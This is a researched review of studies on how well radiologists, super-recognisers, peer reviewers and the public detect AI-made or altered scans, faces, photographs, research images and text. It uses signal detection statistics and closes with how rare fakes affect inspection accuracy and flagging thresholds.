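The five radiologists in this study all specialised in breast imaging. They labelled 436 mammograms, half of them altered, as "real", "not real" or "unsure". Then they studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between the two, and judged 440 new images. The table gives each radiologist's results, counting the few "unsure" answers on real images as false alarms.

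| Reader (years in breast imaging) | Hits / false alarms before training | d′ | Hits / false alarms after training | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% / 6% | 1.0 | 30% / 15% | 0.5 |
| 2 (13) | 51% / 35% | 0.4 | 65% / 51% | 0.4 |
| 3 (12) | 35% / under 1% | about 2 | 51% / 3% | 1.9 |
| 4 (7) | 71% / 6% | 2.1 | 70% / 5% | 2.2 |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% / 39% | 0.1 | 27% / 35% | −0.2 |

The radiologists in the study caught 29% to 71% of the fakes, but that figure is a poor way to rank them. Before training, Reader 2 caught more fakes than Reader 3 but was far worse at telling fakes from real images, because Reader 2 also rejected about a third of the real ones. Reader 5 performed close to chance. The best reader had seven years' experience, half as much as Reader 1.

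Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training showed promise, especially for the more experienced readers, but the d′ values are less encouraging. Readers 2 and 3 caught significantly more fakes after training, but they also raised more false alarms and became no better at telling fake images from real ones. They had mainly become more willing to call an image fake. Reader 1's d′ appears to fall, but the figure is unreliable because this reader also answered "unsure" more often after training. The training consisted only of looking at examples, without explanation, and better teaching might do more.

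Two of the readers also judged lower-resolution versions of the images, and both did better on them. Before training, Reader 1 caught 61% of the lower-resolution fakes, with about the same false-alarm rate as at the higher resolution. The sharper forgeries were more convincing, so a better display may not help an inspector if the forger's software also improves.

### X-rays made from scratch

In March 2026, Mickael Tordjman of Mount Sinai and colleagues published a larger test in the journal *Radiology*, using X-rays generated entirely by AI. According to the Radiological Society of North America's release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), 17 radiologists from six countries took part, and half of the 264 X-rays were synthetic. One set had 154 images of various parts of the body, with fakes made by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The other had 110 chest X-rays, with fakes made by RoentGen,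 a Stanford model built to generate chest X-rays.

The radiologists began by rating the quality of the first set and giving diagnoses, without knowing the study's purpose. The researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Seven of the 17, or 41%, said that some of the images came from AI. This figure is the share of readers who became suspicious, not an accuracy score, and with so few readers its 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 64%. Each reader had by then looked at 77 synthetic X-rays, so a single fake in an ordinary day's work would presumably arouse suspicion much less often.

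Once the radiologists knew that some images were synthetic, they classified 75% of the first set correctly and 70% of the second. Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, which reprints the study's abstract, gives overlapping 95% confidence intervals of 68% to 81% and 62% to 78%, so they may have been equally accurate on both sets. Individual scores on the first set ranged from 58% to 92%.

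Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, quotes Tordjman as saying that the experts missed one in five AI-generated X-rays. If this figure refers to the GPT-4o images, the hit rate for the first set was about 80%. Half of the images were fake and overall accuracy was 74.8%, so the false-alarm rate would have been about 30%. These rates give a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of about −0.2, which indicates a slight bias toward calling images fake. For the second set, an accuracy of 70% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0 if the readers had no bias.

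Radiologists' accuracy did not correlate with their years of experience, which ranged from 0 to 40. Specialists in bones and joints did significantly better than other radiologists, perhaps because the visual cue that readers named most often was overly smooth bone with an outer layer of uniform thickness (47% of cases, according to Hall). The next most common cues were uniform grain (35%) and slightly unnatural soft tissue (30%). Tordjman describes the fakes as "too perfect", with very straight spines, symmetrical lungs and clean fractures. However, these traits are specific to particular image generators, and later versions may lack them.

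Four AI models did the same task. On the first set, whose fakes GPT-4o had made, GPT-4o scored highest at 85.1% but still missed some of the fakes. Its successor GPT-5 scored 82.5%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 59.1%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.5%. GPT-4o's score fell to 75.5% on the RoentGen images.

### Newer image generators

*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reported a similar test with newer image generators from OpenAI and Google. Four radiologists, with 4 to 20 years of experience, judged 320 real chest X-rays and 1,280 synthetic ones, all showing disease. They caught 45.0% of the fakes and mistook 7.6% of the real images for fakes.

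These four radiologists caught 45% of the fakes, compared with roughly 80% in Tordjman's study, but their d′ of 1.3 is almost the same as in that study. The large difference is in the criterion, with a c of about 0.8, which means they were more reluctant to call an X-ray fake. If they had doubted 30% of the real X-rays, as Tordjman's readers apparently did, they would have caught about 78% of the fakes. The two studies used different readers and images, so the match in d′ may be partly luck. Even so, the lower hit rate is poor evidence that the newer fakes are harder to recognise.

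The high threshold is surprising because four in five of the images were fake. The readers called only 37.5% of them synthetic. Nobody had told the readers the proportion, and they may have assumed that most of the X-rays were real, like those they see at work.

### Whole fabrications and local changes

Wang and colleagues made some of their fakes by giving a generator only a written description of the patient and the disease. For the others, they also gave it a real, normal X-ray from someone of the same sex and similar age, and the generator added the disease to it. The radiologists caught 56.1% of the text-only fakes and 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray, and the difference held for both generators and all four diseases. A real X-ray supplies most of the skeleton, soft tissue and grain, which a generator working from text alone has to invent and can get wrong.

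Changes to a small part of a real CT scan seem to be even harder to detect. In *FreeTumor*, Wu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) created artificial tumours for training diagnostic software. To test how realistic they were, they showed 13 radiologists 90 CT scans, each with one tumour or COVID-19 lesion. Half of these tumours and lesions were synthetic. The radiologists knew where to look and what type of lesion it was, but caught only 51.1% of the fakes, with an overall accuracy of 60.8%. These figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 30% and a d′ of 0.6. For pancreatic tumours, the hit rate was 30.8% and d′ was about 0.1, which is close to guessing.

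The next table compares readers who knew that some of the images might be fake. It uses average hit and false-alarm rates.

| What was fake | Study | Readers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole X-ray (GPT-4o) | Tordjman and colleagues | 17 | about 80% | about 30% | 1.4 |
| Whole chest X-ray, from text | Wang and colleagues | 4 | 56% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Chest X-ray based on a real one | Wang and colleagues | 4 | 34% | 8% | 1.0 |
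| Tumour or lesion added to a real CT scan | Wu and colleagues | 13 | 51% | 30% | 0.6 |
| Nodule removed from a real CT scan | Mirsky and colleagues | 3 | 7% | 22% | below 0 |

The studies used different software, types of scan and readers, so only the two rows from Wang and colleagues make a controlled comparison. But the general pattern makes sense, because the more of an image is genuine, the fewer signs of forgery it contains. The mammogram results fit this pattern only loosely, since two of those five readers reached a d′ of about 2 on local changes.

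Results vary in other tests of wholly synthetic images. Li, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection*, had one radiologist judge ultrasound, MRI, CT and X-ray images, half of them synthetic. The radiologist got 72.3% right, which is a d′ of about 1.2 assuming no bias toward either answer, though the images measured only 256 by 256 pixels. In *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism*, nine cardiologists did not do significantly better than chance on synthetic maps of blood flow in the heart muscle. These maps are simple coloured diagrams, with far fewer details for an AI to get wrong than an X-ray.

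Experience may matter more for added tumours than for whole fabrications. The six junior radiologists in the study by Wu and colleagues had a hit rate of 41.5%, against 51.1% for the whole group. In *Label-Free Liver Tumor Segmentation* (2023), a junior reader mistook 72.4% of synthetic liver tumours for real ones, while a senior reader with 15 years' experience mistook 36.8%. Radiologists learn from long practice what tumours look like, which may help them recognise a poor imitation, but they don't necessarily learn to recognise the grain left by an image generator. The liver study had only two readers, so this remains a guess.

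### What a warning changes

Medical readers who have not been warned about fakes judge a good fake as they would a real scan. In *Jekyll* (2021), three medical professionals looked for enlarged hearts in 150 chest X-rays, unaware that 50 of them were fakes showing that condition. Their judgements of the real and fake diseased hearts did not differ significantly. Readers who are not considering whether an image is fake have no threshold for calling it one, so their near-zero hit rate is weak evidence about whether they could see a difference.

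Warning radiologists that scans may have been altered can add false alarms as well as correct detections. Zhou and colleagues measured false alarms alone by giving five radiologists 100 real mammograms before they had seen any altered ones. The radiologists were asked which images were real, without being told that all of them were. Three of the five accepted only 60, 60 and 53 of the images. One of these three, Reader 4, later performed best in the group and accepted 94% of the real images when altered ones were mixed in. Zhou and colleagues suggest that seeing the fakes taught the readers what to look for. If so, a general warning that tampering is possible could produce many false alarms, because it makes people suspicious without telling them what signs to look for.

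A genuine image for comparison helps more. Wang and colleagues retested each radiologist on the fakes they had missed, using only those based on real X-rays. Each fake appeared beside a real X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists picked out the fake in 82% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Part of the gain probably comes from the easier side-by-side format, and a hospital radiologist never knows that one of two images must be fake. An earlier scan of the same patient could still provide a similar comparison. Mirsky and colleagues would rather have the scanner sign each scan digitally, so that radiologists don't have to judge whether it is genuine.

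### How far the results carry over to hospitals

These experiments involved few readers, and readers usually agree poorly about which images are fake. Wang and colleagues measured this agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found 0.31 for X-rays made from text and 0.13 for those based on a real image. When readers differ this much, an average over four or five of them could easily have been higher or lower with other people. Mirsky and colleagues argue that using more than three readers would probably not have changed their results, because the three agreed closely, but that agreement was about diagnoses rather than which scans were fake.

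The share of fakes was also far higher than in any hospital. It was half in most of the tests, three quarters in the first CT-GAN trial and four fifths in the study by Wang and colleagues. Radiologists who see fakes this often can learn what they look like during the test, and they have good reason to stay suspicious. But the experiments withheld information that a hospital would have. Zhou and colleagues point out that radiologists normally see a patient's history and earlier images, which could quickly expose an X-ray that doesn't come from a real patient. A small change to the patient's own scan would be more likely to pass that check.

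The software in the CT and mammogram tampering studies dates from 2021 or earlier, and its makers had to train it on medical images first. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that forgers no longer need to do this training. The researchers used ten image editors, including general-purpose ones from Google and OpenAI, to add or remove signs of disease in chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina, producing 60,000 altered images. While they were preparing the instructions for the editors, an AI model checked each trial edit for anatomical mistakes and triggered another attempt if it found any. A forger who works this way removes the most obvious errors before a radiologist sees the image, so the older studies of local tampering may overstate how much a radiologist would catch today.

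## People tested on fake faces, voices, photographs and research images

Only a few dozen radiologists have been tested on falsified scans, but tens of thousands of other people have judged *deepfakes*, which are AI-made pictures, recordings or texts designed to pass as real. Most were members of the public, so their scores can't be used as a measure of how well experts would do. But there have been enough of these tests to show how much a result depends on the fake, the viewer and the way researchers ask the question.

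*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. On average, people classified 55.5% of items correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

| Medium | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% | 18 |
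| Text | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% | 15 |
| All | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% | 67 |

Every interval includes 50%, so Diel and colleagues could not rule out that people were guessing. The intervals also overlap too much to rank the media by difficulty. Even the top of the overall interval corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6.

The evidence is thinnest for voices. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) reviewed 40 studies in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* and found very little research on fake voices. In one experiment, listeners thought about a third of the voice clips made by inexperienced forgers sounded vaguely like the person being imitated, but no fake convinced them once they could also see the picture. People who are good at spotting fake faces are not necessarily good at spotting fake voices, since *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* found no single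 ability behind both skills.

### What an average near chance can mean

Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies of still face images, with 13,197 participants. Average accuracy was 56.1%, and they conclude that people do better than chance (50%). The average is almost the same as in the earlier meta-analysis, but this estimate is precise enough to exclude 50%. People were more accurate on real faces than on fakes, which suggests a bias toward answering "real". Results varied widely between studies.

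Somoray and colleagues thought the studies in their review were too different to average. When researchers asked directly whether each item was fake, mean accuracy ranged from 57.6% to 75.4%. Other researchers only asked viewers whether they had noticed anything in a video. In one study, viewers mentioned visual flaws in 83% of the cruder face swaps and 44% of the better ones. In another, participants had to guess the purpose of the study, and none of them mentioned manipulated video. These answers, like the diagnoses of radiologists who had no warning, measure only how often people become suspicious unprompted.

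An average near 50% is compatible with very different abilities. In one experiment from the review, viewers correctly classified 91.3% of face swaps, 52.6% of lip-synced fakes and 78.6% of real videos. They did better than chance even on the lip-synced fakes, because they flagged 52.6% of those but only 21.4% of the real videos. Their d′ was about 0.9 for lip-synced fakes and about 2.2 for face swaps.

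Diel and colleagues also calculated, from odds ratios, that people detect 39% of deepfakes, which they describe as below chance. Whether it is below chance depends on how often people also call real items fake. If 39% is the hit rate, and the 55.5% accuracy applies to an equal mix of real and fake items, then people wrongly flagged about 28% of the real items. That would give a d′ of 0.3 and a c of 0.4, meaning that viewers were poor at telling real from fake and reluctant to call anything fake, but not worse than guessing.

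Some groups score below chance. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, showed 110 people 96 faces, half of them made with ChatGPT to match real photographs. Participants judged about 20% of the fakes and about 38% of the real photographs to be fake, with an average d′ of −0.5. People who score this badly can see a difference but interpret it backwards. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, discuss one explanation, which is that GANs produce unusually average faces and viewers take an average face for a real one. When a meta-analysis combines such results with above-chance ones, the average can be near chance even if few people were guessing.

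The strongest evidence that people can spot fake faces comes from a web experiment described in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), in which participants judged real portraits and AI-generated counterparts one at a time. According to a reanalysis in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), they correctly identified 84.7% of the fakes and 85.7% of the real photographs, which gives a d′ of 2.1 with almost no bias toward either answer. They caught 80.4% of the fakes from ChatGPT-4o and 88.9% of those from Google's Imagen 3.

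The ChatGPT image generator in that experiment was newer than the one Kramer and colleagues used, so fakes have not become harder to spot with every release. How the images were prepared may matter more. Kramer and colleagues adjusted the colour, brightness, contrast and blur of each fake to match a real photograph. This could have removed useful cues, since about two thirds of the participants in the portrait experiment said they had relied on a painting-like look or on texture.

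People can also score low because researchers chose difficult fakes. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 people on 120 difficult images, with fakes carefully selected from the image generator Midjourney's output. Participants were 54% accurate and spent an average of 7.3 seconds per image. The result is poor evidence of how well people detect typical AI images, but a forger can select images the same way, so these fakes may be closer to what an inspector of deliberate forgeries would see.

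### Altered details in ordinary photographs

In most deepfake tests, AI has made the whole image or replaced a whole face. Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017), in *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, tested smaller changes made by hand with editing software. They removed sweat and wrinkles from a face, took two links out of a bridge and put a boat on a river. Some changes were physically impossible, such as a shadow that didn't match the light in the rest of the scene. Each participant saw ten photographs, half of them altered, with no time limit.

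In the first experiment, 707 people noticed 60% of the altered photographs and wrongly flagged 28% of the originals, for a d′ of 0.80. In the second, 659 people viewed new photographs, noticed 65% of the altered ones and wrongly flagged 42% of the originals, for a d′ of 0.56. These scores are similar to those of the radiologists who looked for artificial tumours in real CT scans.

People who noticed that a photograph was altered did not always know where. In the second experiment, everyone had to click on the part of the photograph most likely to have changed, even if they had called it genuine. They chose a correct region for 56% of the altered photographs, compared with the 17% to 23% expected from guessing. In 18% of cases, they correctly called a photograph altered but clicked on the wrong place, which amounts to more than a quarter of their correct detections. A colleague may well overrule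 an inspector who correctly flags a photograph but can't say what is wrong with it.

In 10% of cases, people called an altered photograph genuine and then clicked on the right region. Some of these clicks were lucky guesses, but Nightingale and colleagues conclude that people are better at locating a change than at deciding whether there is one. They also suggest that having to find the change made participants look more carefully, because the mean time per photograph rose by 14 seconds and the bias toward answering "genuine" disappeared. But the median time fell from 30 to 24 seconds, so a few very slow participants probably raised the mean.

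Physically impossible changes, which can in principle be detected from the picture alone, were easier to catch in the first experiment. In the second, people did better with added or removed objects than with impossible shadows or angles. The size of the change explained the second experiment's results better. The more an edit altered the image's colour and brightness, the more people noticed it, with a correlation of 0.80 across the 30 altered photographs. The correlation in the first experiment was only 0.34, perhaps because file compression made the changes harder to measure.

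Nightingale, Wade and colleagues followed this up with seven experiments in *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (2019). People again did better with larger errors but still performed poorly overall. Human vision seems to accept shadows that are roughly right. Inconsistent shadows are therefore of limited use to an inspector who only looks at the image and doesn't work out where the shadows should fall.

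### Research images

Fake research images are closer to the falsified outputs an overseer of AI research would have to catch. In *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data* (Hartung, Reuter and colleagues, 2024), 816 students judged microscope images of mouse kidney tissue, eight genuine and eight made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The 290 students who had never seen microscope images of tissue classified 54.5% correctly (d′ of about 0.2). The 526 with experience of such images classified 69.3% correctly (d′ of about 1.0).

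Hartung and colleagues call the experienced students experts, but most were undergraduates, and a practising pathologist might do better. Ten of the experienced students, or 1.9%, classified every image correctly. Both groups of students found the fakes harder to spot when the generator had learned from 15 genuine images rather than three. Fifteen is still very few, and a forger could easily collect more.

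More senior researchers did worse on newer fakes. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 active peer reviewers who had PhDs and more than five years' experience and knew the types of image well. Half of the 104 images came from published papers and were either western blots, in which the darkness of a band shows how much of a protein a sample contains, or photographs of tumours grown in mice. Luo and colleagues made the other half by having OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 alter each of these images so that the experiment appeared to show the opposite result.

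The reviewers caught 38.5% of the forgeries and wrongly flagged 38.5% of the authentic images, so their d′ was zero, no better than chance. This is more worrying than most of the deepfake scores, because the reviewers were qualified, the generator was recent and each forgery reversed a scientific finding. With 24 reviewers, the average accuracy of 50.5% is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, though a different set of images could change it by more.

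Luo and colleagues typically needed five to ten attempts per forgery and discarded the failures, as someone falsifying a paper would, so their result applies only to forgeries good enough to use. The gap between these reviewers and Hartung's students can't show that seniority is useless, because the two tests used different generators and kinds of image. A western blot, which is a few dark bands on a plain background, also gives a reader much less to check than an image of a kidney slice does.

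*When expertise fails* hints that experts can fail to use what they know. Its researchers showed 31 dermatologists four pictures of vitiligo, a disease that causes pale patches on the skin, one of them AI-generated. Trainees picked out the fake more often than senior specialists did. Once they knew the answer, the senior specialists could name biological inconsistencies in the fake, while the trainees had relied mainly on intuition. Because the test included only one fake, the result may depend more on that picture than on seniority. Also, anyone can find faults in an image after learning that it is fake.

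### People with exceptional face recognition

Some police forces identify suspects with the help of *super-recognisers*, people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Gray and colleagues tested whether this ability extends to detecting faces made by StyleGAN3, a state-of-the-art GAN when they collected their data. Participants saw one face at a time and had up to ten seconds to decide whether it was real. Separate groups did the same task after five minutes of training. The training covered typical flaws in generated faces, such as a single tooth in the middle of the mouth, followed by practice on ten faces with feedback.

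| Group | Hit rate, untrained | d′, untrained | Hit rate, trained | d′, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers | 41% | 0.02 | 64% | 0.74 |
| Ordinary participants | 31% | −0.49 | 51% | −0.07 |

The super-recognisers had a clear advantage, but without training it only brought them up to chance. Gray and colleagues think they use cues other than the flaws covered in the training, because the training helped both groups about equally. Part of the benefit of training came from a shift in criterion, meaning how readily participants answered "real". Untrained participants in both groups tended to give that answer, with a c of about 0.3, while trained participants had no bias. Based on the averages, this shift accounts for about half of the rise in the super-recognisers' hit rate.

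Other tests have also found that super-recognisers have little or no advantage. ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) describes an experiment by James Dunn and colleagues with 125 people, 36 of them super-recognisers. The researchers had removed fakes with obvious flaws. Most people got about 11 out of 20 right, and the super-recognisers did only slightly better. Gray and colleagues also cite a study of deepfake videos by Ramon, Vowels and Groh, in which super-recognisers were no more accurate than other people. People recognise a face by comparing it with one they remember, but an invented face has no original to compare it with.

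### What makes people better at spotting fakes

Diel and colleagues found an average accuracy of 65.1% in experiments that tried to improve detection, and Stockner and colleagues found 62.2%. Those figures correspond to a d′ of about 0.8 and 0.6. The 65.1% average includes experiments that gave people AI help or exaggerated a fake's distortions, so it overstates what training alone achieves.

According to Somoray and colleagues, paying people for correct answers and telling them about the dangers of deepfakes made no difference. Warning labels made viewers doubt real videos as well as fake ones, which is consistent with a shift in criterion (a greater willingness to call any video fake). Written tips on what to look for didn't help in two studies. Training worked better when it included examples and feedback on each answer.

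Training can help professionals too. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with intelligence analysts who worked for the US government in 2024. An expert spent 30 minutes pointing out patterns in 50 AI-generated and seven real images, and the analysts were better afterwards at telling the two apart. The lesson included few real images, but including some may have been worthwhile because earlier training had often failed to help people recognise real pictures as real.

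Training that relies on known flaws stops working when the flaws disappear. Gray and colleagues describe two studies of face morphs, which blend two people's photographs so that both can use the same passport. In one, researchers left blurred hair and jawlines in the morphs, and training people to notice them improved detection. In the other, a different team removed these flaws and taught people to look for overly smooth skin instead, and the training had no effect. Newer face generators also leave fewer flaws. Without any training, super-recognisers had beaten chance on faces from StyleGAN2, the predecessor of StyleGAN3. On StyleGAN3 faces, the five-minute training still raised d′, but ordinary participants needed it just to reach chance.

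Training on general impressions might last longer than training on flaws. ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* reports that people improved after researchers drew their attention to six qualities, including how distinctive, symmetrical and expressive a face was, and that the best performers were nearly perfect. However, the training used only StyleGAN faces, and the researchers did not yet know whether it worked on others. It might not, because StyleGAN faces tend to look more average than real ones, and this pattern can reverse with other generators. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* used faces from a diffusion model, the type of generator that has largely replaced GANs, and its participants rated the real faces as less distinctive than the fakes. Someone who had learned to treat a typical face as suspicious would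 be misled.

Knowing the person in a picture gives viewers only limited help in detecting fakes. Somoray and colleagues cite studies in which familiarity improved the detection of older deepfakes. Kramer and colleagues tested whether it also helped with ChatGPT's images of celebrities. As familiarity rose from lowest to highest, the share of real photographs that people accepted increased from 59% to 79%, but the share of fakes they caught fell slightly, from 34% to 29%. By these rates, d′ rose only from about −0.2 to 0.25, while c rose from 0.3 to 0.7, which means that familiarity mainly made viewers more willing to accept images as real.

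Giving people genuine photographs for comparison helped more. When Kramer and colleagues placed each celebrity picture between two photographs labelled as real, d′ rose from 0.10 to 0.46 and the hit rate from about 32% to 56%. The labels seem to matter, because participants did little better than chance in a further experiment without them. Asked which of three pictures was fake, if any, they found the fake in only 33% of the sets that contained one, where guessing would give 25%. Comparison with labelled photographs doesn't depend on a particular generator's flaws, so it may stay useful for longer than artefact training, but Kramer and colleagues tested it on only one generator.

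Viewers can also use their knowledge of the world, for example by asking whether a politician would say what the video shows. Somoray and colleagues describe a study in which people questioned videos with out-of-character statements whether or not the videos were fake. Viewers using this check would catch a careless forgery, but they would also reject genuine statements that were surprising, and a forger can avoid the check by scripting statements that people expect.

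### Readers who recognise AI-written text

The best human scores in this field come from text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had five people who often used language models for writing or editing judge 300 short non-fiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and AI models wrote the other half under the same titles. The five readers' majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

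Russell and colleagues found these readers by accident. In the first round of 60 articles, four people who rarely or never wrote with AI flagged 56.7% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, for a d′ of about 0.1. A fifth reader, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with a similar background, and all did well on the same articles. On average, the fifth reader and the four recruits caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 3.2. They had no training or feedback, so they had apparently learned to recognize AI writing through regular exposure to it.

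The readers' skill mostly held up against a newer model and attempts at disguise. Later rounds tested them on articles from a different company's model, articles that an AI had paraphrased, and articles by OpenAI's more capable o1-pro, written with and without instructions to sound human. Four of the five readers still caught at least 80% of the AI articles in every round. The fifth had caught at least 87% in each earlier round, but caught only 17% of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of those written to sound human. This reader had come to rely too much on informality as a sign of a human writer. The drop did not show in the majority vote, but this reader working alone would have missed most of the o1-pro articles.

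The researchers scored each answer by who had written the article, not by whether its content was true, so these results are evidence only of how well readers detect AI writing. The readers' most common clue was vocabulary that AI models overuse, such as "vibrant" and "crucial". They also noticed formulaic sentences and vague, optimistic endings, but none of these clues shows whether an article is accurate.

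The experiment does show that the 52% average for text in the meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues is not a fixed human limit. Much of the earlier research was done before ChatGPT, when few people had read enough AI writing to learn its patterns. By contrast, reading a lot of false content would not teach anyone to spot it unless they later found out which items were false.

### Confidence and accuracy

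In the study by Russell and colleagues, inexperienced readers rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5, although they were barely better than chance. Experienced readers rated theirs only slightly higher, at 4.39, so an employer could have learned almost nothing about a reader's skill from how confident they sounded. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which is about synthetic legal evidence, cites a similar gap between how well social media users could recognise AI content and how well they thought they could.

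Confidence is sometimes informative. In the portrait experiment, where most people did well, 1,667 participants rated their confidence after finishing, and the more confident ones tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.38). Gray and colleagues also cite a study by Dunn and colleagues in which super-recognisers' confidence tracked their accuracy. Confidence seems more informative where people have some real ability, and least informative on difficult fakes, where an organisation would most want a warning. A supervisor also can't use a correlation across participants to decide which of one person's judgements to distrust.

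Hesitation is a slightly better sign of error, at least within one person's work. The students judging kidney images took a median of 7.0 seconds over correct answers and 7.7 seconds over wrong ones, and the pattern held when Hartung and colleagues compared each student's own answers. Nightingale and colleagues also found that people who answered faster were more often right about altered photographs. Radiologists' long looks before a wrong verdict of "normal" fit this pattern. But a difference of less than a second is too small to pick out individual errors. People are probably quick when the answer is easy, so making inspectors answer faster would not make them more accurate.

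## What happens when falsified outputs are rare

Fakes are much rarer in most real work than in the experiments with scans, faces and photographs, where they usually made up about half of the items. Even after the rise that Topaz measured, fewer than 1% of new biomedical papers contained a fabricated reference.

Rarity makes inspection less effective in two ways. Most flags are false alarms, even if the inspector is as good as ever at telling fakes from sound outputs. Inspectors also tend to miss a larger share of the fakes, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*.

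### Why most flags are wrong

A reviewer who flags 75% of fake outputs and 25% of sound ones would score 75% on a test with equal numbers of each. If the same reviewer examined 10,000 outputs, of which 10 were fake, and flagged them at the same rates, they would catch 7 or 8 of the fakes and raise about 2,500 false alarms. Only about 1 in 334 flags would be correct.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives this share for any base rate p:

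share of flags that are correct = (p × hit rate) / [p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate]

The table applies it to the same reviewer and 10,000 outputs at four base rates.

| Base rate | Fakes caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,750 | 1,250 | 75% |
| 10% | 750 | 2,250 | 25% |
| 1% | 75 | 2,475 | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 7.5 | 2,498 | 0.3% |

The rule is easier to use with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that an output is fake by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 3 for this reviewer. Odds of 1 to 999 become 3 to 999, so a flagged output is still almost certainly sound. A pass is also weak evidence. Of the 7,495 outputs that the reviewer passes, 2 or 3 are fake, so a pass lowers the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3,000.

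Catching more fakes does little to make the flags more trustworthy. If the reviewer caught all ten, the share of correct flags would rise only from 0.3% to 0.4%. Halving the false-alarm rate instead would double the share. A reviewer with a 75% hit rate could flag only 0.075% of the sound outputs if half of the flags were to be correct, which requires a d′ of about 3.85. None of the groups tested on fake scans, faces or photographs came close to that. An organisation could still use the flags to limit a slower, more reliable check to a quarter of the outputs and find three quarters of the fakes.

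### Choosing the threshold

Whether 2,500 false alarms are too many depends on how much harm each kind of error does. An inspector should flag an output if the expected harm of passing it is greater than the expected harm of flagging it. The first is the probability that the output is false times the harm from a miss, and the second is the probability that it is sound times the harm from a false alarm.

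Both probabilities depend on the base rate and on the evidence in the output itself. The *likelihood ratio* measures that evidence: it is how many times more likely a false output is to look this way than a sound one. Putting these together with Bayes' rule gives the best policy, which is to flag an output when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If half of the outputs are fake and both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1, so the inspector should flag anything that looks more like a fake than a sound output. If 0.1% are fake, the threshold rises to 999. In the equal-width model, dividing the threshold's natural logarithm by d′ gives the criterion. The next table shows the criterion for the reviewer in the example, whose d′ is 1.35, and what would happen to the 10 fakes and 9,990 sound outputs.

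| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold (likelihood ratio) | Fakes caught, out of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.5 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 7.5 | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 8,480 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, this reviewer does best by flagging almost nothing, so becoming more reluctant to flag when fakes are rare is not always a mistake. But if a miss is about 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, this offsets the low base rate, and the reviewer should be as suspicious as in a test where half the outputs are fake.

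A false alarm does little harm if the reviewer can settle the doubt quickly, so an organisation that makes doubtful outputs easier to check can set a lower threshold for flagging them. It gains even more if its reviewers are better at telling fakes from genuine outputs. If one miss does as much harm as 100 false alarms, a reviewer with a d′ of 3 would catch 7.7 of the 10 fakes with 117 false alarms, while the reviewer in the table would catch 1.5 with 86 false alarms.

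### How rarity changes what people see and report

The calculations so far assume that the inspector follows a chosen threshold, but people change how they search and answer when targets become rare, usually without deciding to. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched cluttered displays that resembled X-rayed baggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

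In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes a later experiment with images of luggage. Volunteers looked for the same 20 guns and knives among either 40 bags or 1,000. They missed about 20% of the weapons among the 40 bags and about 40% among the 1,000.

One explanation is that people give up sooner when they keep finding nothing. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that as targets become rarer, people look at fewer objects in each image and answer "nothing there" faster. They also make fewer false alarms, which indicates a higher threshold for reporting a target.

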